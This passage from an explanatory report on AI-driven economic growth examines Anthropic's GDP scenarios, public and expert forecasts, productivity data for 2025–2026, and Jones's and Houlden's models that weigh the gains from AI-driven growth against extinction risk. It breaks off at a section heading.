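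In one test, the capital stock rises by only 1 percent, instead of 3, for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. GDP in the extreme scenario is then 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the economy still needs about $39 trillion of extra capital. The average wage ends up 9 percent below its path without AI, instead of 10 percent above it as in the main version. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

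Whether office workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust, and economists have no agreed estimate of that speed. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive pay in the extreme scenario falls 42 percent below its path without AI, and cognitive unemployment is only 2.6 percent. If wages adjust very slowly, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI, but unemployment reaches 24 percent.

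The three scenarios also pair fast AI progress with disruption, though the two need not go together. Korinek and colleagues ran another case that combines the substantial scenario's AI progress with the extreme scenario's automation share, job searches and lack of new tasks, as well as the scarcer capital. In this case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gains.

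Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that unemployment doesn't reduce spending in the model. In a real economy, laid-off office workers would buy less, and some of the people who sell to them would lose their jobs too. This omission matters little in the modest scenario, but it probably makes the extreme one look too prosperous.

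### Why research adds so little

AI does nearly a third of all the work in the extreme scenario, yet the growth rate of the stock of ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. The reason is the way the model pays for research. Research receives a set share of GDP, so AI speeds it up only by making the economy, and therefore the research budget, larger. A budget that is 32 percent larger, or 0.28 in logarithms, raises the stock of ideas in the long run by:

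0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10, or 10 percent

The factor of 0.35 is low because new ideas become harder to find. The gain also takes decades to build up, so only 0.6 percent has arrived by 2030.

In this model, research doesn't improve AI itself. The assumed productivity gains already include any progress that AI systems make by doing AI research. According to Anthropic's web page, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself. The model's research channel covers only the remaining effects of research, so the small research effect is not evidence against the feedback loops studied by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Several of the economists who commented on a draft made the related criticism that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

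### The public's expectations

Anthropic also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said when they thought AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would replace a worker, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a different kind of job. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would.

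Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs for the model. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks. The share of the economy's work that AI affects is then:

6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

Here 0.95 allows for knowledge work that people will still do in person, and 0.62 is the share of workers in cognitive occupations. Among the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030, the median result is GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI and growth of 5.3 percent a year. Anthropic's web page gives the GDP gain as 10 percent. Both figures are close to the substantial scenario, but results for the middle half of respondents range from 3 to 19 percent.

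None of these people forecast GDP. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the US public to forecast it, the median answer was growth of 2.4 percent a year for 2025–2029. The median result in Anthropic's survey implies about 3.7 percent for the same years. The difference may arise because people don't realise what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or because converting their answers into growth rates exaggerates those beliefs.

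Answers to one survey question suggest that the conversion does exaggerate them. The median worker in a cognitive occupation expects that by 2030 AI will be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their hours, whereas the list of tasks implies 71 percent. These workers could be underestimating what AI will do to their jobs. But if 27 percent is right, the model's first input drops from 0.44 to about 0.17, which is below its value in the modest scenario.

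### How a scenario became a headline

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because the model does not include rapid advances in robotics, and they leave out catastrophic risks, financial crises and government responses. Some of the outside economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that are already visible.

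Anthropic, the publisher, sells AI and so has a commercial interest in how people think about it. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the Anthropic Institute, provided direction for the project. Acemoglu and other economists commented on the draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers are out of work, so it isn't simply advertising, but it also implies that AI could be worth extraordinary amounts of investment.

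In 2025 prices, US GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. On 17 October 2026, Clark told finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that, under one of Anthropic's models, US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express quotes him as saying this could happen if AI models spread through the economy "in the coming year", and explains that the figure is not a prediction. Clark admitted that the number sounds "very outlandish", according to the Reuters story carried by Report as *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

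Some of the coverage left out the condition. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* reports that a model "forecasts" the figure and that output could nearly double. Growth from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion is an increase of less than 50 percent. Part of that increase is not due to AI, because the model's economy reaches about $33.5 trillion by 2030 without it.

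Clark's own expectations don't fit the extreme scenario well. A month earlier, according to Nolan, he had told the US broadcaster NPR that AI would spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. In the extreme scenario, the share of suitable work done with AI rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years.

### Consistent scenarios with unknown probabilities

Running a scenario through a model forces its parts to be consistent with each other. If output per worker rises by a third and labour's share of income falls by a quarter, average pay can barely change, so a scenario writer can't also assume that workers become rich. The model also shows how much investment the scenario requires, which is where the figure of $66 trillion in extra capital comes from.

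Running economic models on scenarios also makes it easier to see where two forecasts differ. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of people's work and the US economy grows by 15 percent a year. In GATE, the world economy grows by more than 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated, or by 12 percent with 40 percent automated and all three frictions. The models define automation differently, but they give growth of the same order for similar amounts of it. They differ much more on the date, since GATE's default run has growth of 23 percent in 2027. *AI 2027* fits this comparison less well because its boom depends on robots, which Korinek and colleagues exclude, even though they name it as a benchmark for their extreme scenario.

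Stating the inputs as numbers also makes the scenarios testable. If AI use follows the curves that Korinek and colleagues specify, AI will do or help with 1.9 percent of people's work by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. Present measurements are too rough to distinguish the lower two reliably. For example, if the share of suitable work done with AI in mid-2026 was 15 percent instead of 10, AI was already doing or helping with 2.1 percent of people's work, which is more than the modest scenario's figure for mid-2027.

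A model calculates what follows from its inputs but provides no evidence that they will come true. Ben Moll, an economist who commented on Anthropic's draft, dismisses predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, as does the economist Alex Imas. According to Nolan, one of Moll's reasons is that automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has. The extreme scenario assumes faster adoption, so running the model cannot test this objection.

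## Why the methods give different answers

Moll's objection is about how fast automation can spread, and each forecasting method sets that speed differently. Task accounting bases it on the share of exposed tasks that firms find profitable to automate within ten years. Growth models usually estimate it from past data. In *AI 2027*, it depends partly on governments suspending ordinary rules in special zones.

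| Method | Starting point | Held fixed | Politics and accidents | Probabilities | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accounting | Savings from existing AI tools | AI's abilities, or most of them | None | None, only ranges of inputs | Later savings and adoption |
| Growth models | National accounts and research data | σ and the returns to research | None | Rarely | Fit to past growth |
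| Long-run curves | World output since prehistory | The link between output and its growth | Random shocks at most | Yes, if the equation is right | Forecasts of years left out of the fit |
| Narrative scenarios | Trends in AI's abilities | Very little | Central | Seldom for the whole story | Dated events |
| Surveys | Individual judgment | The wording of the questions | Up to each participant | Yes | Scores over many forecasts |
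| Models run on scenarios | An assumed path for AI | The model's equations | Usually none | None | Inputs, year by year |

The forecasts differ mainly because they hold different things fixed. Acemoglu's estimate is low largely because he assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level for a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objects in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI won't do new things. *AI 2027* holds so little fixed that AI can speed up its own development month after month.

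Leaving out politics and accidents can bias a forecast in either direction. A war or a ban on AI would lower growth, while a government that waived its building rules could raise it.

The methods also differ in how soon anyone can check their forecasts. The AI Futures Project has already graded *AI 2027*'s predictions of dated events, but not its growth predictions. Researchers mostly test growth models against past data, which models that predict slow growth and models that predict explosive growth can both fit.

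### Abilities, bottlenecks, speed and parameters

In January 2024, Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* separated the question of how likely human-level AI is in the next few decades from the question of how fast the economy would grow if it arrived. Experts on both sides agreed that human-level AI would have a big economic impact. The size of that impact depends on how much bottlenecks limit growth, how fast firms adopt AI and add capital, and whether parameters estimated on past data still hold.

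Anthropic's scenarios can be used to compare the effects of AI's abilities and its adoption within one model. TFP rises by 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 13.4 percent in the extreme one, about 19 times as much. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as much work, firms use it three times as often where it could help, and each use saves about 2.7 times as much, measured in logarithms. Adoption therefore accounts for about 37 percent of the gap, and the two inputs that describe AI's abilities account for the rest.

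Bottlenecks are harder to separate from speed, because slow human work holds the economy back only until machines take it over. In the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, steady automation makes output per worker grow in the long run at this rate, provided capital keeps pace:

growth = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

The next table shows how fast tasks would have to be automated for automation alone to produce growth of 10 percent a year. It compares that rate with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks have been automated each year since 1950.

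| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Remaining tasks automated each year | Multiple of the pace since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 7.0% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 5.0% | 2.9 |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 3.9% | 2.3 |

If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones and Tonetti think, automation would have to run at about four times its historical pace to produce double-digit growth. Using GATE's elasticity, which implies fairly weak bottlenecks, nearly halves the required pace, but it would still be more than twice the historical one.

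Whether such a break is plausible depends on how reliable a guide the past is. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy warned that all models simplify, and that one of the simplifications is more likely to matter the further a model gets from the conditions it was meant to explain. This counts against both models of explosive growth and models in which growth stays near 2 percent once machines can do most work.

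Tamay Besiroglu replied that acceleration is close to a historical norm, as the farming and industrial revolutions show. He added that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy technology that already existed, which the leading economies cannot do. But their growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough to grow at that rate.

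### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think the explosion in AI's abilities that technologists predict is already happening and will continue, but they reject the technologists' growth forecasts. They call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They don't present this as a forecast, and they take no position on growth in 2080 or 2100.

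Their baseline is high by economists' standards. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only 3.3 to 3.5 percent growth even with rapid AI progress. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones also accepts that AI's abilities will keep improving very fast but expects only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about future income levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent. They expect most people to give lower forecasts when they start from income levels.

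This exercise is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the final years than it seems. If annual growth starts at 2 percent and rises by the same amount each year, it has to reach about 7.5 percent in the last year for output to double in 15 years, and about 13 percent for output to triple. Someone who finds a tripling believable should therefore find double-digit growth believable by the end of the period. And people judge what is believable from their experience of growth of about 2 percent.

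Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, even in a textbook model, but argue that reaching it soon would require five assumptions to all hold at once, which they consider very unlikely.

The first assumption is fast automation across the whole economy. One objection is that earlier technologies spread slowly. AI Frontiers estimates that the economy took 40 years to adopt electricity and 20 to adopt computers. It also gives the best reply, which is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own adoption by doing compliance work and helping with regulatory approvals. This would help most where paperwork causes the delay, and much less where a law requires a human doctor or nobody has decided who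 is liable when an AI system misses a tumour.

People also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. Moll and Imas name several things that could prevent this, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which are goods and services whose value depends on the person who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to relational goods, much as workers once moved from farms to factories and offices.

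The effect on GDP depends on how far spending shifts. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by spending on each. Suppose the output of automated factories doubles every year while everything else grows by 1 percent. GDP grows by about 10 percent if the factories' products keep 9 percent of spending, but by about 3 percent if their share falls to 2 percent. Investment counts as spending too, so GDP could still grow very fast even if consumers preferred human services, provided that companies kept buying new factories.

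Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, offers the strongest reply about physical inputs. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) reports his result: the economy would double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

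This estimate is better evidence than the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*, because input-output tables cover suppliers, mines and power stations. But it treats labour as free, which requires machines to do all the physical work already, so it depends on the first assumption. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

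Moll and Imas's third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. The Noahpinion blog post *Roundup #80* suggests that people in rich countries may be running out of new things to want. Companies could still buy much of the output in the form of machines for making more machines, but they buy machines because they expect to sell something eventually. Silvana Tenreyro, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), points out in Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026) that demand would fall if investors became less optimistic about the profits from AI.

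The fourth concern is cyberattacks, which the IMF also lists among the risks to growth. For their direct damage to lower growth from 15 percent to 10, attacks would have to destroy an additional 4 percent of output every year, starting at about $1.3 trillion in the United States. The indirect effect could be larger if companies became reluctant to let AI run important systems.

The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Moll and Imas write that all five assumptions need to hold, but this one may not be necessary. Growth reaches 15 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario with almost no contribution from faster research, and Trammell and Korinek's result for automated production doesn't depend on automated research either. The extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but that is a narrower condition than explosive progress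 in all technology.

Moll has also bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Comparing with the peak excludes rebounds from a recession, which the growth question in the 2022 tournament did not exclude.

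At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll's stake shows only that he thinks the chance is below 20 percent, a much weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". MacAskill's side may think the chance is well above 20 percent, since their winnings would be worth less to them in an economy growing that fast. The bet also uses a higher threshold than the essay, so growth of 12 percent would contradict Moll and Imas's claim, but Moll would still win.

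### Coey's critique of Jones and Tonetti

Even if Moll and Imas are right about bottlenecks, the models that measure them may describe AI badly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers Jones and Tonetti's model a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation. But he sees nothing in it specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago.

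Coey first objects that innovation in the model is undirected. A single stock of ideas raises productivity in all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. But companies had the same reasons in the past, and if they were already directing research at bottlenecks, the automation rate of 1.7 percent includes the results. In that case, AI would have to make it easier to solve a chosen problem for the objection to hold. This is plausible, but Coey doesn't try to measure it.

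The model also has no separate feedback loop for AI research. It treats all ideas as one stock, so an advance in AI can't speed up the next advance in AI more than it speeds up anything else. Cunningham and colleagues have modelled this loop and roughly estimate that it is still too weak to sustain itself. Adding it to Jones and Tonetti's model would make growth faster but, on that estimate, would not by itself cause an explosion.

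Coey also doubts that the parameters of research will stay the same, since AI could make new ideas easier to find (a lower β) and raise the return to research effort (a higher λ). For automated research alone to make growth accelerate, λ/β would have to rise from Bloom's one third to more than 1. Even if AI raised λ by half and halved β, the ratio would only reach 1.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Slow growth in human labour would then hold the economy back less. But Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely in a task, so a digital worker that did the same tasks as existing machines would just be more capital. It would change the result only if it could do tasks that existing machines can't.

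Coey suggests that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together, so that better AI would raise human productivity where it is scarcest. He admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them. He does not offer a calibrated alternative, so his critique shows which assumptions may fail but not how much faster growth would be if they did.

### Weak arguments and prior beliefs

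A simpler explanation, from Asterisk Magazine's essay on why technologists and economists disagree, is that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so they shouldn't move people far from what they already believed about how likely explosive growth is. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. Moll and Imas similarly suspect that people who expect very fast growth are extrapolating from their immediate environment to the whole economy.

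The magazine published the essay under its own name, but the author is almost certainly Clancy. The essay is by a sceptic who took part in the 2023 debate. The contents list of Asterisk's issue *03* names only Clancy and Besiroglu as debaters, and Besiroglu argued the other side.

The essay uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as an example. A reader who already expects machines to take over tasks quickly will find the paper's fast simulation convincing, and the paper can't show that the reader is wrong.

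Under Bayes' rule, such a disagreement can persist even when both sides see the same evidence. The median superforecaster ended the 2022 tournament with a 2.5 percent probability of very fast growth, and the median AI expert with 25 percent. Suppose both then see evidence that is twice as likely if very fast growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecaster's estimate would rise to 4.9 percent and the expert's to 40 percent. The evidence would have to be 13 times as likely to bring the superforecaster up to 25 percent, and that same evidence would bring the expert to 81 percent.

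The essay concedes that its argument is partly circular, because it treats any argument that changes nobody's mind as weak by definition. People can also ignore strong arguments. The tournament took place in 2022, before most of the evidence on AI's economic effects existed, so its results can't show that later evidence is weak.

### Productivity, adoption and pay in 2025 and 2026

US labour productivity, measured as output per hour in business outside farming, has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports these official figures, which were published in November.

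AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the average covers a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth also hasn't risen as AI has spread. It was 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish financial daily Parkiet.

Single quarters are even less informative. The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For the fourth quarter, the bureau first announced 2.8 percent but had revised the figure to 1.8 percent by spring. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using people and machines more intensively rose only 0.2 percent over the year, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi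 UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

An AI effect of the size that Anthropic's model implies would be very hard to see in these figures. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did or helped with 1.4 percent of people's work in mid-2026. With a productivity gain of 57 percent where firms use it, the task-accounting formula gives:

0.60 × 0.014 × 0.45 = 0.0038, or 0.4 percent

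That is the total gain in TFP so far, spread over several years. The scenarios will still be hard to tell apart over the coming year. If the gain from each use stays the same, wider use of AI adds 0.1 percent to TFP by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 0.4 percent in the substantial one and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. Labour productivity growth fell by 0.9 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, so even the extreme scenario could start without a visible change in trend. Small effects now are therefore consistent with either modest growth or the start of fast growth.

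GDP also mixes the effects of using AI with those of building it. Tenreyro said world trade grew by 8.3 percent between 2023 and 2025, but would have grown by only 4.6 percent without trade in AI goods. The IMF's main forecast assumes this boom fades. If the boom continued without raising productivity, it would add less to growth and inflation would be higher. Wachter and Wachter find that AI investment is consistent with 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030, a range that includes all but the mildest of Anthropic's scenarios.

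Programming should show economic effects early, because AI has advanced furthest there. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson observes that programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, as he thinks it should have if AI had made them much more productive. That inference holds only if customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they don't, total pay can fall while productivity rises, much as computers' share of business income fell while chips improved. Flat pay could mean either that AI helps programmers less than it seems or that the extra code isn't worth much.

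About 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that the share was below 10 percent in most sectors. It recommends watching whether adoption accelerates in regulated industries such as health care. Faster adoption there would show that institutions are less of an obstacle than sceptics think. This is a good test because the scenarios differ more in adoption than in early productivity growth.

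AI Frontiers also proposes a test based on wages, but it works less well. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and tradespeople hold up, AI Frontiers would conclude that Acemoglu is right and AI can do only the easy tasks. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages in cognitive work fall by 11.5 percent while other wages rise by a third, so the same pattern could appear in an economy growing by 15 percent a year. Labour's share of output is similarly ambiguous. It fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest since records began in 1947. Automation by AI would lower it, but capital's share was already rising before generative AI spread.

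Current data can still count against the most extreme near-term forecasts, such as the 23 percent world growth in 2027 from GATE's default run. US business output outside farming grew by 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

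## Models that weigh growth against extinction risk

*AI 2027* has the same economic boom in both of its endings, and in one of them AI then kills nearly everyone. A few economists have modeled whether such a boom is worth pursuing by weighing the chance of great wealth against the chance of extinction. In these models, the best choice ranges from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to refusing a one-in-80,000 chance. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how much a year of life is worth.

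### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a very simple case. A planner who acts for everyone can run a powerful AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year there is a probability δ (the hazard rate) that the AI causes human extinction. Both stop when the planner switches the AI off, and survivors keep the consumption they have reached forever. To simplify further, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once:

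consumption = c₀ × e^(gT)

probability of survival = e^(−δT)

The planner chooses T to maximise the probability of survival times u(c), the utility, or well-being, a person gets from a year at consumption c. Death has a utility of zero.

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) per year in expected utility, because everyone might die. It also raises consumption by g × c per year, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain:

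u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

Jones bases today's v on the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about that figure when they assess safety policies. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. That is about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption, so v starts at 6.

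Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a hazard rate of 1 percent. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on risk aversion (γ). If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and with today's consumption set to 1, v equals 6 + ln c:

6 + ln c = 10, so c = e⁴ = 54.6 and T = 4 / 0.10 = 40 years

The probability of survival is e^(−0.40), or 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which also starts at 6:

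7c − 1 = 10, so c = 1.57 and T = ln(1.57) / 0.10 = 4.5 years

The chance of extinction is then 4 percent. Both results agree with those in Jones's paper, which also covers γ = 3.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at switch-off (today = 1) | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard rate is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on at any value of γ in the table. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up".

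The sudden switch from 40 years to none also depends on v starting at 6. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones puts average US consumption at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. A planner with logarithmic utility and a hazard rate of 2 percent would then run the AI for five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction.

### The ceiling on utility

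When γ is 2, the utility function in Jones's example is 7 − 1/c. It equals 6 at today's consumption and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. The average American therefore already has six sevenths of the maximum utility, which is too much to gamble for the remaining seventh. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

Jones uses a second model to test how much the ceiling matters. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

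| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

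However, the ceiling is hard to defend over long periods. In a forum post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products can raise it. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI leads to new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones, a model with a fixed ceiling undervalues the growth.

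### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table assume that AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner then accepts an extinction risk of more than 25 percent even at γ = 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they offset that risk directly.

The calculation for γ = 2 shows how little of this comes from growth. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and mortality adds to that rate. Expected welfare is the ceiling of 7 divided by the combined rate, minus a shortfall that shrinks as growth gets faster:

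no AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

AI with 10 percent growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

AI with 10 percent growth and half the mortality: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0

The highest acceptable risk in the last case is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the highest acceptable risk would still be 26 percent.

The case for taking such a large risk therefore depends on AI being the only way to get the medical advances. If ordinary research halved mortality just as soon, only the faster growth would be left to justify the risk, and the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 would fall to 4.3 percent. Jones compares AI only with a world in which mortality never improves.

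The planner also adds up the well-being of everyone alive, so a larger population counts as a gain. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster. Jones gives another example in which the number of births is fixed and the future isn't discounted. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

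Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. Suppose AI delivers infinite consumption and γ is 2. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent is mostly a result of dividing by the combined discount rate, which is only 0.05 percent in that case and makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much as the future without it.

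### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the planner switches AI off. Houlden assumes instead that it continues to grow by 2 percent a year, and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent hazard rate, the optimal period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. The period is shorter because switching AI off lowers growth by 8 percentage points instead of 10, and because survivors have a richer future to protect. Other cases change less, especially those in which AI brings growth of 30 percent.

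Houlden also considers pausing before anyone uses the AI, to give safety research more time. In one example, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers the hazard rate from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if the utility function curves gently and either the discount rate is low or the hazard rate falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the cases where it isn't worthwhile, the loss from delay outweighs the gain in safety, and the value of the future falls by around 0.4 percent.

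Houlden then looked for the best length of pause if each year of waiting cuts the hazard rate by 10 or 20 percent. His original results justified a pause in only a few cases. In August 2025 he announced that an error in the code had made it settle on a local optimum instead of the best overall choice. This can happen when short pauses lower welfare but long ones raise it, because the search stops when a slightly longer pause is worse. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in some more cases. Houlden left the old table in the post, so its zeros, which mean no pause, are unreliable.

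Even the corrected results assume that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden acknowledges that a pause would make AI safer only if it came with investment in safety research.

### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will be developed and estimates how much people should spend on making it safer. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within twenty years and a life is worth $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per person, and Jones uses a round figure of 5 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

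Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

Paying $100,000 makes sense only if the money removes the whole risk. In the model's baseline, half of the risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. In another 33.1 percent, spending nothing was best, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

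The baseline result in a March 2025 version doesn't fit Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures income over ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life ten times too valuable relative to income. With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and it becomes positive only if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most scenarios.

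Smaller amounts could still be worth far more than they cost. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 1 percent of a year's GDP on safety, about $300 billion, removes 0.7 percent of the removable risk. If the same spending removed 10 percent, the chance of extinction would fall by 0.05 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $5,000 per person and cost $850 per person. The case for spending therefore depends on how much risk safety work can remove, and Jones has no data on that.

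### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

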